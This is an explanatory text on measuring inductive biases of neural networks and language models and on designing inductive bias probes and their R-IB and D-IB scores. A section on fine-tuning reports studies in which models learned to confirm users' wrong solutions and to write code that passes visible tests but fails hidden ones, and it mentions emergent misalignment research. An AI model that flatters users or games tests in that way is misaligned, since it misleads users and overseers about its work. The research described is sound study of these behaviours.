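These 2020 results are for networks with one encoder layer and one decoder layer. To get closer to the design of language models, Kharitonov and Chaabouni also tested a transformer that shares weights between its encoder and decoder. It showed the same inductive biases as the standard transformer on all four tasks. This suggests that the results don't depend on whether the weights are shared, but it doesn't show how pretraining on a large body of text would affect them.

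### Why one run is not enough

Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn different rules, and averaging their results hides this. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on English questions that fitted both "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main auxiliary", using 50 seeds for each training set. Every network was perfect on new ambiguous sentences, but in some runs, accuracy on sentences that separated the rules swung back and forth during training. The runs that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy under the main-auxiliary rule.

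The choice of rule depended partly on a second task, in which the networks had to copy statements unchanged. In some of these statements a clause interrupted the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the main-auxiliary rule. When all the copied statements had this form, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The question examples were ambiguous in both cases, so an experimenter who checked only those would miss the cause of the difference. Variety also matters, since transformers trained on ambiguous data with little variety never generalised hierarchically at any depth tested in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024).

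Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran 80 seeds per setting on the same question task. With a training set in which 90% of the copied statements favoured the main-auxiliary rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70%, reported alone, could mean that each network applies the rule inconsistently, or that 70% of the networks always apply it and the rest never do. A histogram of accuracy across seeds distinguishes the two cases, as does the fraction of seeds that agree perfectly with the rule.

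### A bias learned from a few categories

The networks discussed so far started from random weights. Feinman and Lake show how earlier training can create a bias. They use a study in which 17-month-old children learned four new object names over seven weeks. Each name referred to objects of the same shape but varying colours and materials.

In the simplest version of the experiment, an object is a string of 60 bits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. A network with 30 hidden units learns to name the objects. The names follow shape, and the experimenters shuffle colour and texture. The names in the training data are unambiguous, but the data leave open how the network will treat new kinds of object. The test presents an object whose shape, colour and texture are all new, along with three others that each match it in one property. The experimenters take the network's choice to be whichever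 of the three produces hidden-layer activations most similar to those of the first object.

Two categories with six examples each were enough to raise the share of shape choices from about a third to 71%. A convolutional network that received images needed somewhat more data, reaching 75% with eight categories of six examples each. Learning a colour bias took less data than learning a shape bias.

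The image experiment also shows why comparing against an untrained network is important. When the experimenters drew textures directly onto the coloured shapes, even a network with random weights favoured shape, so they moved texture into a separate image channel to remove this bias. If they had tested only the trained network, they would have attributed its preference for shape to training, when part of it came from the images.

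### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

With a large language model, the small training set can go in the prompt. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave sixteen labelled texts to two GPT-3 models, the original and one trained further to follow instructions. Two features of the texts predicted the label equally well. For instance, the texts with label 1 might all be positive film reviews and those with label 0 negative restaurant reviews, so that either sentiment or subject could explain the labels. They then tested each model on 1,200 texts for which the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and averaged the results over three sets of sixteen examples.

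A feature's score is the percentage of these test texts on which the model's label agrees with the feature. The table gives the score for the feature the original dataset was meant to capture.

| Intended feature and its rival | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment, film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment, genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
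| Entailment, shared words | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Toxicity, average over several rivals | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Entailment here means the first of two sentences implies the second. On this task, the original model relied on genre or shared words, while the instruction-tuned model relied on meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks.

The toxicity scores are harder to interpret. The task has only two labels and the features always disagree on the test texts, so every answer agrees with exactly one feature. A model that guesses at random scores about 50%, as does one that relies on some third feature unrelated to either. In the string tasks above, by contrast, the experimenter can see when a network's output matches none of the rules.

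Si and colleagues also tried to change the preferences. In one condition, they replaced half of the sixteen examples with texts on which the features disagreed, labelled according to the rival feature. This raised the instruction-tuned model's agreement with the film-or-restaurant feature from 7.6% to 99.3%, but its agreement with punctuation only from 0.9% to 2.0%. In the punctuation case, the model still labelled 98% of the test texts by sentiment, although eight examples contradicted that rule. This goes beyond an inductive bias as defined here, because the sentiment rule no longer fitted the examples. Adding a written explanation to each example raised agreement with punctuation to 49.5%.

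The GPT-3 experiments date from January 2023, and current models may have different biases. These experiments require only a model's output labels, so researchers can run them on any model they can prompt.

### Ambiguous data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data are often ambiguous by accident. A company may want its chatbot to be encouraging, for example, and collect conversations in which the praise happens to be deserved. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) creates such ambiguity on purpose. In one of its designs, the correct responses contain an irrelevant detail, such as a date, that the incorrect responses lack. A model can fit these data by learning to prefer either correct answers or answers with that detail.

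*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of mathematics problems in which the user always proposes a correct solution and the model learns to praise the user before solving the problem. The rules "praise correct solutions" and "praise whatever the user proposes" both fit the training data. The researchers then test the model on problems where the user's solution is wrong and count how often it confirms the solution.

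Their main question concerns a different ambiguity. They put the same system prompt (a standing instruction, such as to adopt a playful manner) before every training example. The data then fit both "behave this way under this prompt" and "behave this way always". To see which the model learns, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it under one prompt and tested it under others. They did this for four behaviours:

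- confirming the user's wrong solutions
- mentioning goblins
- reasoning concisely
- writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones

With 15 training prompts and two base models, this produced 120 fine-tuned models. The score, *narrowness*, is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. A high value means the behaviour was largely confined to the training prompt.

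Narrowness varied widely, and part of the variation was predictable before fine-tuning. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from this average to the one for the model's default prompt. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with a mean correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

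To test whether the distance has a causal effect, they first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default, then taught it the new behaviours under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for confirming wrong solutions, and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on code. As with Feinman and Lake's networks, earlier training changed how the model generalised from the next dataset. In another run, the first stage of training hardly moved the playful prompt towards the default, yet narrowness for wrong solutions still fell to 16.9 points. Extra training of any kind may therefore explain part of the drop, which weakens the evidence a little. For cheating on code, narrowness in that run rose to 26.0 points.

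An experimenter can also use the ambiguity to steer a model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains a model with an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then removes the instruction at test time. The model can fit the training data by showing the trait only when asked. The paper reports that models generalise such traits broadly by default and that only instructions whose meaning suits the trait prevent this. It covers only supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from a reference persona. This cut cheating on coding tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested.

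Generalisation from fine-tuning can also be a matter of degree. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting ideological shift was smaller on test questions further from the training topics but still influenced a separate task about gender bias, so neither "only on this topic" nor "everywhere" describes these models well.

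### When the list omits the right rule

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's appendix contains a clear example of how a missing rule can mislead. They trained networks on one string of a's and an output three times as long. With ten a's in training, a test input of eleven a's separates four rules:

| Rule | Number of b's for eleven a's |
|---|---|
| Memorise | 30 |
| Twenty plus the input length | 31 |
| Ten plus twice the input length | 32 |
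| Triple | 33 |

Of the LSTMs without attention, 92% followed the rule "ten plus twice the input length", which had a description length of 0.65 nats. An experimenter could easily have tested only tripling and memorising. Both would have scored zero on perfect agreement, a sign that the list was missing a rule. Description length would have been more misleading. It was 22.26 nats for tripling and 53.81 for memorising, which would suggest a preference for tripling even though none of the networks followed it. It is therefore important to check that the winning rule's description length is low, as well as lower than its rivals'.

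Short lists can mislead in research on language models too. *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow task, and researchers often summarise it with one overall rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), using eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. But their eight categories are also a list chosen by researchers. Si and colleagues, who chose their features by hand too, suggest clustering the data to find candidates automatically. Other methods don't use named rules.

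### How far the results carry over

Small changes in training can alter the preferred rule. The LSTM without attention that counted in every seed used dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training (half, in this case). Without dropout, the network did not count perfectly in any seed, and memorising became the preferred rule, at 16.52 nats against 56.23 for counting. Network size mattered less. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of layers, the number of hidden units and the number of values that represent each symbol, and the preferred rule changed in three of 136 combinations. In one of the three, the transformer on the "thrice" task switched from memorising to composing when it represented each symbol with 256 values instead of 16.

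They use dropout to explain a conflict with earlier work by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, who used a dropout rate of only 0.1 and found that LSTMs generalise linearly on English grammar tasks. The appendix only partly supports this explanation. Without dropout, the LSTMs lost their preference for the hierarchical rule on nested strings but showed no clear preference for the linear rule.

Surface properties of the data can have similar effects in fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response lengths in the training data largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

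A preference found on toy strings also may not hold on richer data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni ran a version of the "thrice" comparison on SCAN, a larger artificial dataset that pairs commands with the actions that carry them out. Its 14,670 training examples include the command "jump" only on its own, and the 7,706 test examples combine it with other words. The transformer's accuracy was close to zero under both rules, but composing took about 7,300 nats and memorising about 23,700. It therefore favoured composing, whereas on the simpler "thrice" task with its original settings it had favoured memorising.

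The reversal may have occurred because the SCAN transformer was larger, or because its training data included many other commands in combination, from which it could have learned how combinations work. Kharitonov and Chaabouni favour the second explanation. They conclude that a preference for memorising does not cause these networks to fail on SCAN, although the toy task alone would have suggested that it does.

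## Building synthetic datasets from a postulated world model

The inductive bias probe samples functions of the postulated states at random, so the investigator doesn't have to list candidate rules. The investigator must first make five choices, which Vafa and colleagues made differently for each of their three settings.

| Choice | Line walker | Othello | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Position on the line | The 8 × 8 board | Masses, relative position and relative velocity |
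| Mapping from input to state | Follow the moves | Play out the moves | Read the state from the simulator |
| Admissible functions | Any 0/1 labelling of the states | Any 0/1 labelling of the states | Linear functions |
| Distribution over datasets | Random sequences, coin-toss labels | Random sequences, coin-toss labels | Random orbits, labels from a random projection |
| Distribution over test inputs | Beginnings of 1,000 random walks | Beginnings of 210 openings | Held-out orbits |

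The choice of states determines what counts as a mistake. A learner that tracks both the walker's position and the number of moves so far may treat R and RRL differently, although both end at position 2, and this would lower its R-IB. If the investigator had included the number of moves in the state, a learner that tracks only position would have a lower D-IB instead. By choosing a mapping from inputs to states, the investigator also assumes that the input determines the state, which is a problem for orbits.

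### Discrete states

For the walker and Othello, the recipe is short:

1. Draw 100 input sequences at random and work out the state of each.
2. Toss a fair coin for each state, and give the resulting 0 or 1 to every sequence in that state.
3. Repeat until there are 100 datasets of 100 examples.

The researchers then fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset and collect the predictions of all 100 copies on the same held-out inputs.

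The coin makes every labelling of the states equally likely. This is the uniform distribution used in the no-free-lunch theorem, restricted to functions of state, so the recipe treats states as unrelated categories. A bias towards giving neighbouring positions the same label therefore doesn't help a learner on average.

Five positions can be labelled in 32 ways, two of which give every position the same label, so about six of the 100 datasets can't show whether the learner separates positions. A hundred random sequences will almost certainly include all five positions, so a learner that knows the states can get every held-out label right. When there are more states than examples, some states must go unlabelled, as position 3 did in the two-example dataset. For those states, the learner can be scored only on whether its predictions agree with each other.

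The test inputs determine how much each state counts. In a long random walk with every legal move equally likely, the walker spends 2/13 of the time at each end and 3/13 at each of the three middle positions. Among random pairs of inputs that end at the same position, 77% end at one of the middle three. R-IB for the walker therefore mostly measures behaviour where all three moves are legal.

### Continuous states

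Assigning labels by coin toss doesn't work for orbits, because two orbits almost never have exactly the same state. Any set of labels is therefore a function of state, and requiring consistency excludes nothing. The investigator has to restrict the functions instead. Smooth functions give similar outputs for similar states, so labels on some orbits carry information about others. Linear functions are the simplest case. The state has six numbers, so a linear function without a constant term has six weights. Six suitable examples determine it, and a hundred are more than enough.

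For one planet and its sun in a plane, the six numbers are two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues built each dataset as follows:

1. Draw 100 orbits at random and compute the state at each time step.
2. Draw 50 sets of six random weights from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each set projects a state onto a single number.
3. Keep the projection that best preserves the distances between states.
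4. Pick one time step at random from each orbit, and use the projected number there as its label.

The third step uses the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Take three states described by two numbers each: A = (0, 0), B = (10, 0) and C = (0, 1). A and C are close together, and B is far from both. Projecting onto the first number gives 0, 10 and 0, so A and C stay close, and the correlation between the distances before and after projection is 0.87. Projecting onto the second gives 0, 0 and 1, so A and B get the same value despite being far apart, and the correlation is zero. Labels from the second projection would make a learner that follows the states look erratic, because distant states would often have the same label.

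The choice of units matters in this step. Vafa and colleagues drew planet masses between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ solar masses, and the orbits were up to 42 astronomical units (AU) in size, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In those units, a planet's mass hardly affects the distances or the labels. But if the investigator first rescales all six numbers to have equal spread, the planet's mass accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in a typical random projection.

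### What a failure on linear functions leaves open

A function can be linear in one description of a state and non-linear in another that contains the same information. For example, a planet's orbit can be described by the planet's position and velocity, or by the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) call models that use the first description Newtonian and models that use the second Keplerian. They found that the number of past positions in a transformer's context influenced which kind of model it learned.

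The half-length a of the ellipse, for instance, satisfies 1/a = 2/r − v²/GM, where r is the distance from the sun, v is the planet's speed, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. With GM = 1 and r = 1, speeds of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 give half-lengths of 1.00, 1.27 and 1.79, so equal steps in speed produce unequal steps in a. A learner biased towards linear functions of the ellipse's parameters would extrapolate badly on labels that are linear in velocity, even if it had encoded the orbit perfectly.

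A failure on linear functions therefore shows only that the learner lacks a bias towards linear functions of the six numbers. It might still be biased towards non-linear functions of them, or have the information but not use it for this kind of task. Success would show only that the learner has a linear bias, not one towards gravitational force, which isn't a linear function of the six numbers. Vafa and colleagues also tested force directly.

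### Shortcuts that imitate knowledge of the state

In chess, a transposition occurs when different move orders lead to the same position. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of d4, d5, c4 and c4, d5, d4. Othello also has transpositions, and they create a shortcut.

In Othello, players take turns placing discs. Each disc stays on its square for the rest of the game, but changes colour whenever the opponent traps it in a line between two of their own discs. Two move sequences that reach the same board must therefore contain the same moves in some order, but sequences with the same moves don't always reach the same board. From the standard starting position, (d3, c3, c4) and (c4, c3, d3) lead to the same board, but (d3, c3, f5, e3) and (d3, e3, f5, c3) do not. In this second pair, the disc on d4 ends up white after the first sequence and black after the second.

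Vafa and colleagues realised that such exceptions rarely occur in randomly sampled games. In the sample, two sequences almost always reach the same board if and only if one is a reordering of the other. A learner could therefore score well by tracking which squares are occupied and ignoring the colours of the discs. This problem is less severe for the line walker, because sequences such as RRL and RSS end at the same position without being reorderings of each other.

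The dataset that removes the shortcut starts from a list of all legal ten-move openings and a randomly chosen board that many of them reach. It contains every legal reordering of the moves that lead to that board, which gives 210 openings. They all fill the same ten squares, so the final boards can differ only in colour. A learner that ignores move order would make the same prediction for all 210 openings and could not tell any of the boards apart.

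The fix works completely only for full openings. The inputs also include the beginnings of each opening, from one to ten moves long, for a total of 2,100 inputs. Each move adds a disc, so inputs of different lengths always have different boards, and about 90% of random pairs differ in length. A learner could separate those pairs just by counting moves. Counting alone couldn't fit every dataset, because boards with the same number of discs often have different labels, but fine-tuning may stop before a network fits its data perfectly.

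Another problem is that repeated inputs raise R-IB even if the model has learned nothing about the board. Othello has only four legal first moves, so the 210 one-move beginnings contain at most four distinct sequences, and any learned function gives identical inputs the same prediction. Scoring only full openings would avoid both problems but make the test smaller.

### Can the input determine the state?

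A state is *identifiable* if the input determines it, and the investigator should check this before training anything. Suppose a walker on a line starts at a random, hidden position. The moves RSS would take it from position 1 to position 2, but from position 3 to position 4. The final position can't be computed from the moves alone, so a low score would not be evidence about the learner.

The moves determine the state for the ordinary walker and for Othello. For orbits, the mapping to states comes from a simulator that knows the masses, while the network receives only positions. By Newton's law of gravitation, a sun of mass M pulls a planet of mass m at distance r with the force

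F = GMm/r².

Newton's second law gives the planet's acceleration as F/m, so

acceleration = GM/r².

The planet's mass, m, cancels because the gravitational force on the planet is proportional to m. *Higher-Order Gravitational Models* (Arenas-Uribe, 2026) derives the same result for any light body near a much heavier one. The planet's initial position, initial velocity and GM determine its path. An observer can recover GM from the path by multiplying the acceleration by r², but cannot recover m.

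Vafa and colleagues used planets with masses from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses. If the lightest and heaviest of these start in the same place with the same velocity around the same sun, they follow the same path. But the force on the heavier planet is 10,000 times as large, so no learner could predict both forces from the path alone.

Even if we account for the planet's own small pull on the sun, the relative path determines only the sum of the two masses. The relative acceleration becomes G(M + m)/r², so a slightly heavier planet with a correspondingly lighter sun produces the same path.

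Some quantities related to force, including its direction and the acceleration, are still identifiable. In one test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1. The rescaled force is (r_min/r)², where r_min is the distance at closest approach, so the masses cancel and the force can be computed from the path alone. They did not rescale when they tested force magnitudes across many systems.

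### A general test for identifiability

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) automates the identifiability check for AI agents that design experiments. It builds a matrix with one row per observation and one column per unknown parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the observation changes with the parameter. If the matrix's rank is lower than the number of parameters, its null space contains a combined change in the parameters that leaves all the observations the same, at least to first order.

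For the relative path of a planet, the columns for the sun's mass M and the planet's mass m are identical. The null space therefore contains the direction (1, −1), which corresponds to adding mass to the sun and taking the same amount from the planet. Even if the rank is full, the parameters may be too hard to separate in practice. Shetty and Braga-Neto set the threshold at a condition number of 10⁸, where the condition number measures how close a matrix is to losing rank.

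The rank at a single parameter value can also be misleading. For example, if an observation equals b³x², its derivative with respect to b is zero at b = 0, even though one measurement at any positive x determines b. The method therefore classifies a parameter as unrecoverable only if the rank is the same at nearby parameter values.

It then checks whether any other experiment of the same kind would help. In one of Shetty and Braga-Neto's simulated worlds, two hidden charges affect the motion only through their product, so charges of 1 and 1 give the same paths as charges of 2 and 0.5. Different starting positions or longer recordings can't distinguish these pairs. Shetty and Braga-Neto also prove that no score based only on predictions for experiments of that kind can detect the difference. The same problem arises in pretraining on orbits, where the accuracy of next-position predictions doesn't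 depend on the mass a network attributes to a light planet. The training therefore doesn't push the network to represent that mass.

Benchmark designers can miss this problem. Shetty and Braga-Neto examined DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which models investigate simulated worlds and explain how they work. In two of its public worlds, the marking scheme gave credit for a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. All 15 attempts that produced accurate trajectories in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with five of nine in worlds where experiments could identify the correct explanation.

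### Two modified orbital designs

Vafa and colleagues tried two changes to their orbital design that bear on the missing mass. In the first, they pretrained a transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with each body between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² solar masses and positions measured from the common centre of mass. If the bodies have masses m₁ and m₂ and are a distance r apart, the first accelerates at Gm₂/r² and the second at Gm₁/r². Both masses are therefore identifiable if the input includes both paths. From the first body's path alone, an observer could recover only m₂³/(m₁ + m₂)².

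This solves the problem in principle, but precision may still be an obstacle. The original design rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins across 100 AU, each about 0.014 AU wide. Two bodies with a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses, in a circular orbit 20 AU apart, take almost 900 years to complete an orbit, so their relative position takes more than five weeks to change by the width of one bin. Half of the original sequences used weekly observations, from which the network would have to infer the acceleration of such a pair using very coarse data.

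The second change was to put two labelled points from each test path into the fine-tuning data, then test the model on the rest of the path. The masses are constant along a path, so in a linear function of state they add the same amount to every label on that path. A learner that knows the weights on position and velocity can find this amount from one labelled point. Similarly, a learner that knows the inverse-square law can find the force along the whole path from one labelled point. If the force is 4 units at distance 1, it must be 1 unit at distance 2, whatever the masses are. Vafa and colleagues used the same method when they tested force magnitudes on 1,000 systems.

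The labels now supply the information that the path lacks, which makes the task possible but also changes it. The learner has to work out a constant for each path from two examples, store it in its weights and apply it to the right path later, rather than extrapolate to a completely new system. A network might fail at this even if it has learned mechanics well, or it might do fairly well near the labelled points by simple interpolation. The orbital model still scored poorly when Vafa and colleagues combined the two changes, so the missing mass is a less likely explanation for its failure, but the difficulties with precision and memory remain.

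The oracle receives the masses directly, so its success shows that the task is possible given the masses, but not that it is possible from the path alone.

### Questions for planning or reviewing a test

- Can a program compute the state from exactly the tokens that the model receives? One way to check is to search the simulator's output for identical inputs with different states.
- How much does each part of the state change the input after rounding?
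- Does the oracle receive anything that the input cannot supply? If so, a second oracle should receive only the identifiable part of the state.
- Do the states leave out anything the model needs for its original task, or include anything it doesn't need?
- Which functions of state can the datasets contain, and do the results change with the units or with another description of the same state?
- How many states have no labelled example in a typical dataset, and how many datasets give every state the same label?
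- What would a crude learner score if it used only the length of the sequence, the last move or the set of moves regardless of order?
- Do the test inputs contain duplicates, and do a few common states account for most of the pairs?
- Do the test inputs come from new systems, or from systems with labelled points in the fine-tuning data?

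## Fitting the model and scoring the functions it learns

Once the datasets exist, the experimenter repeats the same three steps for each one:

1. Load a fresh copy of the pretrained network, with a new output layer that predicts labels instead of next tokens.
2. Fine-tune the copy on that dataset alone.
3. Run it on a fixed set of held-out inputs and store its predictions.

Vafa and colleagues do this 100 times. The result is a table with one row per dataset and one column per held-out input, so each row records one learned function. For Othello, the table has 2,100 columns and 210,000 predictions. All the scores come from this table, so an experimenter who keeps it can later group the inputs into different states and recompute the scores without more training.

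Each run has to start from the same pretrained weights. If a model trained on one dataset were reused for the next, its predictions would still partly reflect the first dataset's coin-toss labels, which would look like a bias. The held-out inputs also have to be the same in every run, because the general version of the score compares predictions on two inputs across all datasets.

The loop takes little compute for a network of this size. In the main Othello experiment, each copy trains for 100 steps on 100 examples, so the 100 runs take 10,000 steps in total. Vafa and colleagues used the same number for a single run on gravitational force.

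In the force experiment, the researchers tried learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ and kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on held-out data. This makes a failure harder to blame on a badly chosen learning rate. But it also picks, from several learners, the one that extrapolates best. To measure the bias of a given learner, it is safer to fix the settings in advance or choose them by how well the network fits the training examples.

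The fit to the training examples needs checking. A copy that still gets a third of its training labels wrong hasn't yet learned a function that fits the data, so its predictions don't show which of the fitting functions the model tends to learn. R-IB and D-IB don't detect a poor fit because they compare predictions only with each other, so a learner that reversed every label would get perfect scores.

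### Fine-tuning or a prompt?

The experimenter can also put each dataset in the model's prompt. Ghosh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires a lot of computation during training, whereas in-context learning requires it at inference, when the model makes its predictions. With 100 datasets and 2,000 held-out inputs, the inductive bias probe needs 200,000 predictions, each from a prompt containing all 100 examples in that dataset. At 50 tokens per example, the prompts total about a billion tokens, although storing the shared part of each prompt would reduce the computation.

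Vafa and colleagues had this problem with three commercial reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune the models, which are proprietary, and the full procedure was too expensive. Instead, for each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions from an orbit, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values in a single reply. They didn't mention in the prompt that the values were forces.

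Getting all the predictions in a single reply takes much less compute than getting them in hundreds of separate ones. But the model's earlier answers are then in its context as it generates the later ones, so two predictions may agree because the model copied one from the other. Five datasets are also too few for a precise average.

Some networks can only be fine-tuned. For example, a network trained on Othello moves has board squares as its tokens, so its input has no place for a label.

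Fine-tuning tests how a few gradient steps change the pretrained model, while prompting tests how the unchanged model uses new information. A low score with either method doesn't show that the model is unable to make the inference. In Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity experiment, the fine-tuned model failed because it always chose names that had been targets during training, whatever the question. They then had a model draw inferences from the training data in context, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose to about the level of in-context learning.

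When Lampinen and colleagues tested in-context learning on their largest datasets, they put only one document in eight into the prompt, partly because long contexts caused interference. Ghosh and colleagues could use at most 32 examples when they compared all 18 of their models, since some had short context windows. They also found that the choice of symbols for writing an artificial language affected in-context learning more than it affected fine-tuning, and that results were worst with tokens the model had barely seen in pretraining. Experimenters who use prompts should try several pairs of label words, since a poor score with "0" and "1" may be due to the choice of labels.

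### From predictions to R-IB and D-IB

Write m_D for the function that the learner returns after fitting dataset D, and φ(x) for the state of input x. Draw a dataset D and two held-out inputs x and x′ at random. Then

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Vafa and colleagues estimate these probabilities by sampling 2,000 held-out inputs, comparing the predictions for pairs of them and averaging over the 100 datasets.

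Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, with two held-out inputs in each. In one of the datasets, state A has label 1 and the other two have label 0.

| Held-out input | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of its state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner's prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three pairs share a state. The predictions agree for two of them but differ for b₁ and b₂, so this dataset contributes 2/3 to R-IB. Twelve pairs come from different states, and the predictions differ for eight of them, so it also contributes 2/3 to D-IB.

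A learner that got all six labels right would also score 2/3 on D-IB here, because the correct labels for B and C are the same. Of the eight ways to label three states, two give every state the same label and the other six single out one state, as in the table. A perfect learner scores 0 on the first two and 2/3 on the other six, for an average of 1/2. The average is the same for any number of states, because any two states have the same label in half of the possible labelings.

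The raw scores are therefore hard to read. A perfect learner gets only 0.5 on D-IB, while a learner that tosses a coin for every input gets 0.5 on R-IB without following the states at all. Rescaling fixes both problems:

rescaled R-IB = 2 × raw R-IB − 1

rescaled D-IB = 2 × raw D-IB.

The table shows the average scores of four simple learners when the three states are equally common.

| Learner | Raw R-IB | Raw D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
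|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same output for every input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent coin toss for every input | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Treats B and C as one state | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The last learner has to give B and C the same label, even when the dataset gives them different ones. Whichever label it chooses, its predictions for A and B differ half the time, and the same is true for A and C. Its predictions for B and C never differ, so the average over the three pairs is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

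This score depends on how common each state is among the held-out inputs. If B and C each account for 45% of those inputs and A for 10%, most pairs from different states consist of one B and one C, and the same learner's rescaled D-IB falls from 0.67 to 0.31.

Different failures can also produce identical scores. A learner that is perfect on two thirds of the datasets and returns a constant on the rest also gets 1 and 2/3. The experimenter can distinguish it from the learner that merges B and C by using the stored predictions to compute the rate of agreement for each pair of states. For the merging learner, the rate is 1 for B and C and 1/2 for each of the other two pairs. For the learner that sometimes returns a constant, the rate is 2/3 for all three pairs.

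### Which end of the scale is best?

In the caption of their results table, Vafa and colleagues define 1 as perfect performance and 0 as equivalent to a noninformative model. In their appendix, they reverse the scale, so that after rescaling 0 is perfect accuracy and 1 is random guessing. But in the same sentence they add that large values indicate a stronger bias towards the state, which agrees with the caption.

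The appendix's description can't be right for D-IB. A perfect learner and a random guesser both have a raw D-IB of 0.5, so no rescaling can map one to 0 and the other to 1. The caption makes sense if "noninformative" means random guessing for R-IB and a constant output for D-IB.

The published R-IB scores must have been rescaled in some way, because some of them are below 0.5. If a share p of the inputs in a state receive label 1, two inputs drawn at random from that state have the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5. Anyone who wants to compare new scores with the published ones should check the formula in the code released by Vafa and colleagues. From here on, a perfect learner scores 1 on both scales.

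### Reading the two scores together

A model that always gives the same output gets a perfect R-IB, and one that gives random outputs gets a perfect D-IB, so neither score means much alone. Vafa and colleagues compare the pair to a classifier's precision and recall, which also need to be read together.

If a learner's predictions have nothing to do with the states, any two inputs receive the same prediction with some probability a, whether or not they share a state. The rescaled R-IB is then 2a − 1 and the rescaled D-IB is 2 − 2a, so they add up to 1. For example, a learner that gives label 1 to a random 90% of inputs has a = 0.82, which makes its R-IB 0.64 and its D-IB 0.36. An R-IB of 0.64 is therefore not enough to show that a learner uses the states.

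The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 equals twice the difference between the rate of agreement within states and the rate between states. This excess is 1 for the perfect learner, 2/3 for the learner that merges B and C, and 0 for the constant and the coin tosses. A positive excess doesn't prove that the learner tracks the state itself, because a related feature, such as the length of an Othello sequence, can also produce one.

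Vafa and colleagues summarise the two scores with the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which equals 1 for a learner that ignores the states. The ratio becomes unstable as D-IB approaches 1. For example, it is 5 when R-IB is 0.05 and D-IB is 0.99, even though such a learner hardly respects the states. The excess, R-IB − (1 − D-IB), is only 0.04.

### When the outputs are numbers

Two predictions of a continuous quantity are almost never exactly equal, so the general version of the inductive bias probe asks how well one prediction can be used to guess another. Vafa and colleagues define the *extrapolative predictability* of two inputs as

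I(x, x′) = − min over h in H of E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ].

Here h turns the prediction for x into a guess at the prediction for x′, H is the set of allowed functions h, and ℓ is a loss such as the squared error. The average is over datasets. The value is never positive, and 0 means the guess is always exact.

The choice of H can change the extrapolative predictability a lot. Suppose that on three datasets a learner predicts 1, 2 and 3 for one orbit, and 2, 4 and 6 for another. If H contains only the identity function, the guess for the second orbit is the prediction for the first. The squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, and the extrapolative predictability is −4.67. If H also contains doubling, the guesses are exact and the extrapolative predictability is 0. Vafa and colleagues use only the identity for orbits, so they count two inputs as similar when the learner's predictions for them are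 close.

To know how similar the predictions ought to be, they compute the same quantity for an *oracle*, which receives the true states. For each dataset, the oracle returns the admissible function of state that best fits the examples:

m*_D = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ( g(φ(x)), y ) over the pairs (x, y) in D,

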